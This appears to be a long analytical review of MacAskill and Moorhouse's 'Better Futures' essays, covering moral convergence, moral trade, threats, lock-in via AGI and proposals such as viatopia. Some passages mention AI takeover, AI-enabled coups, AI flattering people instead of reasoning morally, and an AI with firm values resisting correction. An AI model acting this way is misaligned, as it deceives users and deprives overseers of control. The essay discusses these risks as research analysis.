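The argument is stronger if realism is false. On the version of anti-realism that Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on, the right outcome for each person is roughly the one they would prefer after ideal reflection. Ethics then has many free parameters, which neither facts nor logic can settle. Two people who become classical utilitarians must still agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences is best, and on which physical structures produce it most efficiently. If most experiences yield less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best, a small disagreement about the target deprives each of them of most of what they want. People must also choose how to reflect, for example how much weight to give intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their present values.

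Many people reply that humans are similar enough to converge with one another, even if aliens and AI systems would reach different views. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this middle position less plausible than either broad convergence or almost none. They argue that shared human preferences are too vague to pick one kind of experience out of an astronomical number. Something outside human nature might, such as much stronger arguments for one view, but that would lead aliens and AI systems to that view too. This reasoning is good if a great future has to be that specific. It has little force against someone who would count any recognisably human civilisation as a great success, an attitude that Moorhouse called "humanity forever" in the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*.

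Another reply, from some readers of the essay's drafts, was that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this would help, but they doubt that such preferences will last. Someone who expects them to last may be like a six-year-old who is sure that a classmate will be their best friend forever. The strength of the preference matters as well. Suppose a person controls a tiny share of all resources, and thinks resources used as others wish are worth a fraction w of what they would be worth if used as that person wishes. To that person, the whole future is then worth about w of what it could be, so it counts as mostly great only if w is at least about a half, which takes more than mild goodwill towards others.

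### Advice from AI systems

Advanced AI could help people reflect far more than they can now. It could correct factual and logical errors, and might find moral arguments that no human would have thought of. Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI systems will very probably become better at ethical reasoning than any human, but they don't expect everyone to follow the advice. People might let an AI adviser reason only within their religion or their environmentalism, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. They might also reject its conclusions. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, they would conclude they should spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present.

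*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the fullest case for deferring to AI. Matthew Adelstein wrote it under that pen name while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought. He argues that AI systems could be wiser, more virtuous and faster than people, and that people should eventually let them make most high-stakes decisions. The systems would first have to show that they are aligned, good at philosophy, consistent, open to changing their values and reliable in less important roles. He thinks they should pursue moral truths if any exist, and otherwise act as a parliament of the views that people would reach on reflection, with a view held by 30% of people getting 30% of the seats. Adelstein guesses that such a compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of an optimal world, and that a world guided by no particular moral view would achieve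 less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

Adelstein favors handing decisions to superintelligent AI mainly because he expects people to ignore its moral advice. If it told them that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously, he thinks most would not care much. But people who ignore an AI's moral advice also seem unlikely to give it control. Adelstein has several answers. People already hand the future to later generations whose values they don't share, and a company may choose a more capable successor as chief executive despite some disagreements. If digital minds gain political rights, their numbers could give them control without any single decision to hand it over. Humans could also keep the solar system and run it by common-sense values, while AI systems used distant space for whatever is best. This last arrangement is a form of trade, and it requires much less moral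 motivation from people.

People may also be unable to recognise an AI that is good enough at ethics. Moorhouse noted in the discussion thread that skills are much easier to train when they have many uncontroversial correct answers, and people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. An AI might learn something that resembles moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear. Moorhouse also doubted, in a Forethought podcast with Adelstein about the proposal, that AI systems could improve enough at philosophy by evaluating their own work.

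### Whether wealth makes people altruistic

Wealth might lead people to spend more on others even if their values never change. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person whose satisfaction is

U(x, y) = f(x) + y

where x is spending on herself, y is spending on others, and each extra unit of x adds less than the one before. If f(x) = 100 ln x, for example, the 100th unit she spends on herself adds about as much as a unit given away, and she gives away everything beyond that. With 200 units she gives half, and with a million she gives 99.99%. If she cared only a hundredth as much about others, she would start giving at 10,000 units, and with a billion she would still give away almost everything. After an AI-driven boom, the people who decide how society uses its resources could be millions or billions of times richer than people are today.

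The weak point of the hopeful view is its assumption that selfish wants run out. Someone might want twice as many blissful copies of themselves, a collection of galaxies, or a bigger monument than a rival's. Others might devote their fortunes to a mistaken ideology. As evidence, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which at a 5% real return yields $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. But billionaires reinvest most of their income, and the essay puts giving at perhaps 20–50% of what they spend. That share is a better test because the model concerns how people divide their spending, and it fits the hopeful view fairly well. It doesn't show what the saved money will eventually buy, or whether the giving goes to the right causes.

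Altruists might also gain influence by being patient. If they save more than others because they care about future people, their share of wealth will grow. But patient people can also be selfish or wrong about ethics, and compound growth may be too slow if people make the most important decisions soon.

### Moral trade

In his summary, MacAskill calls partial convergence combined with trade the most likely way to get close to eutopia. Moral trade is an exchange between people with different values that each side thinks makes the world better. For example, if Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering. The motivated group could be small, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider minorities as small as about one person in a million, or around 8,000 people today.

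In the main example, most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group are total utilitarians. The majority take the Milky Way, which gives them nearly everything they want, and the utilitarians give up almost nothing because they take the rest of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies. Groups could also trade because some want resources sooner or are less willing to take risks. In other cases they could share resources, for instance by creating beings who are both blissful and wise, which would please both hedonists and those who value wisdom. AI systems could find such deals with little effort and make contracts that nobody can break.

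These gains shrink if both sides hold linear views, because each then wants as much of the universe as possible. Suppose two such groups each control half of all resources. Without a deal, each can achieve half of the maximum value on its own view. A shared project that used all the resources would be worth joining only if it achieved more than half of the maximum on both views. If the best use of matter on each view is very specific, probably no project would come close. Superficial similarity between the groups doesn't help. Two groups that worship different gods, for example, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

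How good the outcome is on a linear view therefore depends heavily on how many resources the view's supporters hold before trading. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in N is an altruist, altruists will make up about 10/N of the people with linear preferences. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, for example, that share is about 1%. If the linear groups divided distant space according to their numbers, about one person in 20 would need to be an altruist for altruists to get half of it, and the altruists would also have to agree on the correct view.

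The timing of the bargain matters too. People who bargain before they are rich might be content with a comfortable life and let others have the distant galaxies. Once they have all they want of the goods with diminishing returns, they may want galaxies as well. People may also be more willing to accept a fair procedure before they know where reflection will lead them. Trade can also fail, for example if a majority bans what a minority values most, or if power is so concentrated that nobody taking part in the bargain holds the correct view.

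### Threats

People who can make binding deals can also make binding threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of their resources through extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system could easily distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining. They say they have not studied the problem closely, and that researchers publish little about it because publicity could make threats more likely.

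The damage from threats depends on how heavily bad things count. Suppose people who make threats spend 1% of all resources on the worst things they can make, and everyone else puts the other 99% to the best use. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, a loss of 2 percentage points. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction at 0.

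The table shows whether Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would lead to a mostly-great future. The middle column covers the case where people spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats.

| The correct moral view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods, bads not much heavier | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
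| Bounded, scores goods and bads separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, bads not much heavier | Unlikely unless it combines well with other views | Unlikely unless it combines well with other views |
| Linear, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

For the case where nobody carries out threats, the verdict on bounded views that score goods and bads separately looks too generous, because threats are only one possible source of bads. "No Easy Eutopia" describes a version of these views with a very low ceiling, on which the future can't be mostly great if even one part in 10²² of resources goes to bads of any kind.

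### Self-interest and seeking power

Perhaps a great future doesn't require anyone to aim at the good. Most people have pursued wealth only for themselves and those close to them, and the whole world has become richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think self-interest could produce a mostly-great future if value lies entirely in good experiences and people can recognise the best ones by having them. But the best experiences might be possible only for beings very unlike humans, and self-interested people would have no reason to create additional happy lives that don't benefit them. They could even create miserable digital servants.

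A pessimist about both convergence and trade might decide to gain as much power as possible and impose the right values. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer with a calculation. Suppose someone has a billionth of the world's power, in a world without convergence. By that person's values, the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if they controlled everything. A lifetime of successful power-seeking might multiply their power by 100 and raise that figure to a millionth. If humans, aliens and AI systems would instead broadly converge, with S at 80% and F at 10%, then raising S by 0.001 percentage points or F by about 0.0001 percentage points would add about as much value.

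Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that one person's career can achieve more than this. If 10,000 people together cut the risk to survival by ten percentage points, each would contribute 0.001 points on average, so the claim is plausible, but not by a wide margin. The comparison also assumes that value in the two worlds can be measured in the same units. MacAskill says he would probably care less about what happens on a cosmic scale in a world without convergence, which strengthens the conclusion for him but not for everyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that the calculation fails for extremely powerful people. Someone who could go from 1% of the world's power to 10% would gain far more than a millionth, so the people best placed to seize control need some other reason not to.

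### How low the estimate should be

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put F below 1%. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade later led him to raise it to nearly 10%, and closer analysis brought it down to 5–10%. He reached this range by judgment, not calculation. In his summary, he sets s-risks aside, which he calls "a big caveat".

Threats could reduce the estimate to zero. Suppose people put 10% of resources to the best use and the rest to worthless uses, so F is 0.1. If threateners then use 1% of all resources, taken from the worthless part, to make the worst things they can, F falls to 0 if bads weigh 10 times as much as goods.

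A reader in the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why anyone should aim at eutopia if, according to the series, people will probably miss it. The reader compared society to a ship and proposed improving it so that it reliably reaches better waters, even if it never finds the island of eutopia. If no future is worse than extinction, an F of 10% implies at most an 11% chance of a near-best future, so the reader is right that failure is likely. But 11% is far larger than the tiny probabilities that make a gamble seem fanatical. Better reflection and fairer bargaining would serve both aims. The aims conflict when a pleasant and secure society would permanently rule out something much better, and the choice then depends on how much better that alternative could be.

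## Whether action now can improve the very long run

Better reflection and fairer bargaining can raise F only if their effects last, and many longtermists doubt that they would. They argue that an action might improve the next century, but over millions of years so many other events will intervene that the action will make no predictable difference. On this view, extinction is the exception because it is permanent. If this "wash-out" objection is right, people who care about the long run should work on survival however low F is, because they can't change it.

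MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, replies that the objection rules out more than its supporters intend. Even extinction partly changes who occupies this region of space, since another species or aliens might replace humanity. AI takeover is a clearer case, because an AI that disempowered or killed everyone would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Preventing this improves the long run only if a human civilisation would be better than the AI's. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that comparison while refusing to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

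A sceptic can answer that an AI civilisation devoted to making paperclips is easy to rank below a human one, but that nobody knows how to rank the distant descendants of two human superpowers. MacAskill replies that human-directed futures also differ enormously in value. That may be true, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict which would be better. His argument works against people who think all such comparisons are hopeless, but not against those who accept only the easy ones.

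### How effects could last

To answer the objection fully, MacAskill needs effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. He calls this persistent path-dependence. He finds "lock-in" less helpful because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, when rulers who could change society but never choose to would have the same effect. "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the best definition he knows, which is that an event locks in a feature of the world if it greatly reduces uncertainty about how that feature will turn out in the long run. Society can keep changing after such an event, as long as where it ends up depends on the event.

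Very little in history seems to have fixed the future in this way. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Regimes and ideologies have changed because rulers died, couldn't control what the next generation believed, and faced rivals, rebellions and new inventions. He thinks advanced technology could remove all these causes.

The most important such technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can. Suppose a dominant government wants a constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then gives it authority over the police and the army. It stores copies in many places so that no single attack can destroy them all. The government can reload the original to check that the AI systems doing the daily work still follow the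 constitution as first understood, even as they learn and change. MacAskill compares this to a US Supreme Court that could ask James Madison what he meant. Two countries could make a permanent treaty in the same way if each could verify how the other had trained its AI systems. All of this requires solving the alignment problem, since an AGI with slightly wrong goals would pursue those goals instead of enforcing what it was meant to.

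Rulers might also live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who did die could design their successors, because most future minds will probably be digital and their makers will choose what those minds want. A dictator whose subjects were all designed to sincerely approve of him wouldn't need surveillance. A democracy could entrench its values too, by giving every new mind the moral opinions of the day. People may even edit their own minds. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might push ordinary people to do the same with their own opinions.

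Other changes would protect a settled order from disruption. A civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face no upheaval from new inventions, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without one, borders might stop moving if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be much easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to cross light years in full view, using information about the target that was years out of date. The defender could surround the system with dust that destroys anything moving near the speed of light, or threaten to wreck whatever the attacker wanted.

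The first owners of distant stars might therefore keep them for as long as they liked, whether they arrived first or won an auction. This allocation could happen soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy.

### Escape velocity

A regime doesn't need permanent control at the start. It might be secure for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Whether it works depends on how fast the danger falls. If h(t) is the regime's risk of losing power per year at time t, its chance of lasting until time T is

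exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

This chance stays above zero for ever only if the risk added up over all future time is finite, which requires h(t) to fall faster than 1/t.

The table shows a regime's chance of still holding power under three assumptions. In the last two columns, the first term lasts 10 years and each later term is twice as long as the one before.

| Time since the start | 10% risk every 10 years | 10% risk every term | Risk starts at 10% and halves every term |
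|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 150 years | 21% | 66% | 82% |
| About 10,000 years | Almost 0 | 35% | 81% |
| About 10 million years | Almost 0 | 12% | 81% |
| About 1.3 billion years | Almost 0 | 6% | 81% |

With a 10% risk every term, the yearly risk declines roughly as 1/t, so the regime is certain to fall eventually, but it has a fair chance of lasting millions of years first. If the risk also halves every term, the yearly risk declines roughly as 1/t², and the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever. Nearly all the risk then comes in the first 150 years, so opponents who wait longer than that have almost no chance of seeing it fall.

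These results require the risk to keep shrinking towards zero. If it never fell below one in a million per year, the regime would have almost no chance of lasting a billion years. No regime in history has come close to that level of safety, so the argument depends on AI making regimes far more stable than any has ever been. In MacAskill's more modest example, the American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries, and those values could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and has AI systems enforce them.

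### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates, without showing a calculation, that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average, so he expects events before 2100 to resolve about a third of the current uncertainty about the future's value.

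If F is low, the claim that most of the fall in variance has other causes follows fairly easily. Suppose S is 0.8, a surviving future has a 10% chance of being worth 1, and every other outcome is worth nothing. The variance is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074. Learning whether civilisation survived the century would remove only 0.0016 of it, about 2%. Anyone who accepts these numbers and expects the variance to fall by a third must think that most of the fall comes from events that determine how good the surviving future is.

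The figure of a third is harder to support, because it depends on how soon AGI arrives and on whether people use it to entrench themselves. On the second point, MacAskill argues that people with power have regularly tried to make their position permanent. In the thirteenth century, for example, Pope Innocent III called a crusade to eradicate Catharism, a Christian sect. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350.

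He cited Metaculus forecasts from 2025 that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. Some forecasters now expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The most bullish of them had previously given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, but also that many sceptics remain.

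If these forecasts are right, this century is more likely to determine much of the long-run future, but there is less time to influence the outcome. MacAskill and Trammell had said that the case for entering a new field is stronger if AGI is at least three years away.

### What people could do

*Against Maxipok* points out that people may be able to influence whether lock-in happens, when it happens, and what gets locked in. MacAskill's Forethought essay on practical proposals, *How to Make the Future Better*, therefore covers ways to keep options open as well as ways to steer towards better outcomes.

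The first way to keep options open is to prevent autocracy after AGI. A small group could seize a country if the country's AI systems were loyal to one leader, had secret loyalties, or gave only that group access to powerful weapons and strategy. MacAskill suggests training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and limiting what even senior executives can do with their company's models. He also wants to stop any single country from dominating the world, because even a democracy might become autocratic once its rulers no longer needed human workers or soldiers. US allies could keep some bargaining power by expanding their role in making advanced chips.

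Countries could also delay claims on space. For example, an agreement might take effect only once the space economy reached 1% the size of Earth's, or a new treaty might require international consent before anyone travelled beyond the solar system. Few people would object to such clauses now because few expect them to matter. For other major decisions, MacAskill recommends laws and institutions that expire unless people renew them. Countries set up Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But expiry dates can also set off expensive struggles for influence at each renewal.

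MacAskill also wants to slow the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI improves AI. He thinks most leaders would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because such rapid change could remove them from power. The United States could use a secure lead to slow down, or offer to share the benefits with China. Avi Parrack's *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, which Forethought published in October 2026, argues that the United States could slow down and keep its lead because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

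People who agree on slowing down may still disagree about when. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* wanted an immediate pause, to give people time to work out how to make AI good at moral reasoning. Another participant estimated in reply that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help with that work, and preferred an international pause in two years to one now. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues suggests that waiting is risky, because superhuman AI researchers could arrive within that time.

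The proposals for steering the long-term future start with the values of AI systems. Much safety work aims to make AI accept correction or to prevent it from doing harm. MacAskill would also give it good values, ideally the motive to do whatever turns out to be good. Such an AI could advise leaders honestly, and if it did take over, it might leave people a flourishing society on Earth. He thinks it is easier to give an AI a good way of reasoning about ethics than a correct list of values, because an AI that reasons well can fix its own mistakes. But he doubts that companies will build AI like this, since they prefer predictable and uncontroversial products. He also concedes that developers who lost control of an AI would probably have failed to give it good values too.

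Another proposal is to decide early what rights digital beings should have, before the people who profit from owning them get used to doing so. MacAskill expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights. He also favours better ways of making collective decisions. Researchers have known for decades about better voting methods than picking one candidate from a short list, but institutions rarely adopt them because a new method shifts power. AI advisers could help voters and officials understand issues, and donors could pay for AI to research these questions as soon as it is good enough.

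Many of these proposals also affect survival.

| Proposal | How it could help survival | Where the two aims could conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the intelligence explosion | Gives researchers more time to make AI safe | The easiest way to slow down may be a single dominant project, which concentrates power |
| Preventing autocracy | Testing and security make AI harder to steal or misuse | Speeding up AI in democracies could fuel an arms race |
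| Delaying claims on space | Reduces one cause of great-power rivalry | Delays independent settlements that could outlive a disaster on Earth |
| Giving AI good values | Makes AI less likely to want to harm people | An AI with firm moral views may resist correction |
| Rights for digital beings | AI systems that are paid and treated well gain less from a takeover | Granting too many rights too early could make AI harder to control |
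| Preventing disasters that kill billions but not everyone | Often the same work as preventing extinction | The likeliest disasters may not be the ones most likely to kill everyone |

The most serious conflict is over putting all advanced AI development under one organisation, which might make it easier to go slowly and test carefully but could also give that organisation control of the world. MacAskill concludes that such plans look worse once people care about flourishing as well as survival.

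### Viatopia

All these proposals raise the problem of what to aim for when nobody knows what the best future looks like. MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents as an intermediate stage. A society in viatopia is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody in it yet knows what that future is. He compares viatopia to a good education for a teenager who hasn't yet chosen a career.

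MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians pick an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias often look terrible to later generations. Others prefer to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together and people must decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, gains from trade, a wide range of possible futures, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

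The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This stability is a form of lock-in, and a government strong enough to stop everyone else from locking in the future might be able to do so itself. The idea of viatopia doesn't resolve this tension.

MacAskill and Toby Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity becomes safe and then takes its time to work out what to do. This is now one candidate for viatopia, along with a grand bargain that divides the universe between value systems. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that something like a long reflection could be fairly short, because AI could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. But Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?*, published by Forethought in November 2026, says that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". Faster research would remove only part of the wait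 if people must live with new values before they can judge them.

MacAskill promised later essays on what a viatopia would look like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page, which lists his work up to April 2026, includes essays on an international AGI project and on the character of AI systems, but no sequel with "viatopia" in its title.

### Whether the proposals would work

MacAskill says that he hasn't vetted his proposals deeply and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful. He and Trammell guess that flourishing work is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival work, and their supplement raises specific worries about it. Some people will oppose it, for example because they want to keep using AI systems without giving them rights. Other problems, such as who should own distant galaxies, will become urgent only late in the intelligence explosion, when AI systems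 can do most of the thinking and early human work may be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell think such work can be worth doing even if it deserves a 90% discount.

They also argue that flourishing covers many separate problems, and that it would be surprising if all of them were hopeless. People can already work on small versions of these problems, such as which values to give current AI models and who may own minerals from asteroids, and the answers might set precedents. But precedents matter only if powerful people later respect them. Moorhouse wrote in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he wouldn't expect binding space treaties to hold. He still thinks space is worth researching because some policies don't depend on treaties, though he doesn't want it to become the next big cause in effective altruism.

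Some evidence suggests that the ideas are spreading. Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, which puts extreme power concentration second. This shows that people in a sympathetic movement have listened, but not that anyone has improved the long-term future.

Work on flourishing could also fail because the outcome is already settled. If F is 0.5 because society could go either way, effort might change the outcome. But F could also be 0.5 because success is either certain or impossible and nobody knows which, in which case effort achieves nothing. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* models this uncertainty and recommends favouring problems whose difficulty is better understood, other things being equal. It describes the effect on priorities as meaningful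 but not game-changing.

Even a successful intervention may have lasting effects that are not good. *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives much stronger reasons to expect lasting effects than to think anyone can know whether they will be good or bad. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's review, notes that some events may settle the future in ways nobody can foresee. The reviewer still expects MacAskill's proposals to help on average if this century has lasting effects.

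Trying to improve F can be worthwhile even if we are unsure whether an action will raise or lower it. On MacAskill's main numbers, closing a given share of the gap in F is worth 36 times as much as closing the same share of the gap in S. If an action moves F by that share in the right direction with probability p, and by the same amount in the wrong direction otherwise, its expected benefit is multiplied by 2p − 1. With p at about 51.4%, it would still match work that reliably closes the same share of the gap in S. But for something like a change in which superpower dominates, it isn't clear that anyone can predict the direction of the effect even that much better than chance.

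The direction to push in is clearest for dictatorship. MacAskill argues that people who seize total power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, that a dictator never has to face opposing arguments, and that rule by one person removes the benefits of moral trade. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that most predictably bad lock-ins would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. On that definition, much of MacAskill's programme is existential risk reduction, but it still directs effort to dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, that work on extinction and AI takeover could miss.

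### Whether aiming high invites recklessness

If great futures are rare and very valuable, someone might gamble everything on reaching one, for example by giving all power to a ruler with supposedly good values. The toy model from "No Easy Eutopia" lends this some support, because the average value of the future rises from about 0.031 to 0.167 if one ruler does equally well or badly on all five factors. Even a ruler who was worse than everyone else, averaging 0.36 on each factor instead of 0.5, would do as well overall.

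MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but would not act on it without much more investigation, given how badly centralised power has worked in the past. The model also leaves out rulers who would make the future worse than extinction. He adds that people resist anyone who tries to take power from them, and that power may corrupt even those who sincerely believe they would use it well. He recommends building systems that spread power and help people cooperate.

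In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, the reader who had compared society to a ship asked whether aiming at eutopia was a kind of fanaticism. Moorhouse replied that nobody should simply maximise the chance of a great future, since a strategy that did so might have a lower expected value than a safer one. He treats a strategy's effect on that chance as a rough guide to its expected value. He added that even if the option with the highest expected value were a desperate gamble, a person could still deny that it was right to take it.

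Moorhouse hopes that aiming for great futures and making ordinary improvements will mostly require the same actions, and gives opposing concentrated power as an example. A reader pointed him to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who describes cases where the nearest improvement leads away from the ideal. In those cases the two aims require different actions, and Moorhouse's hope doesn't help us choose between them.
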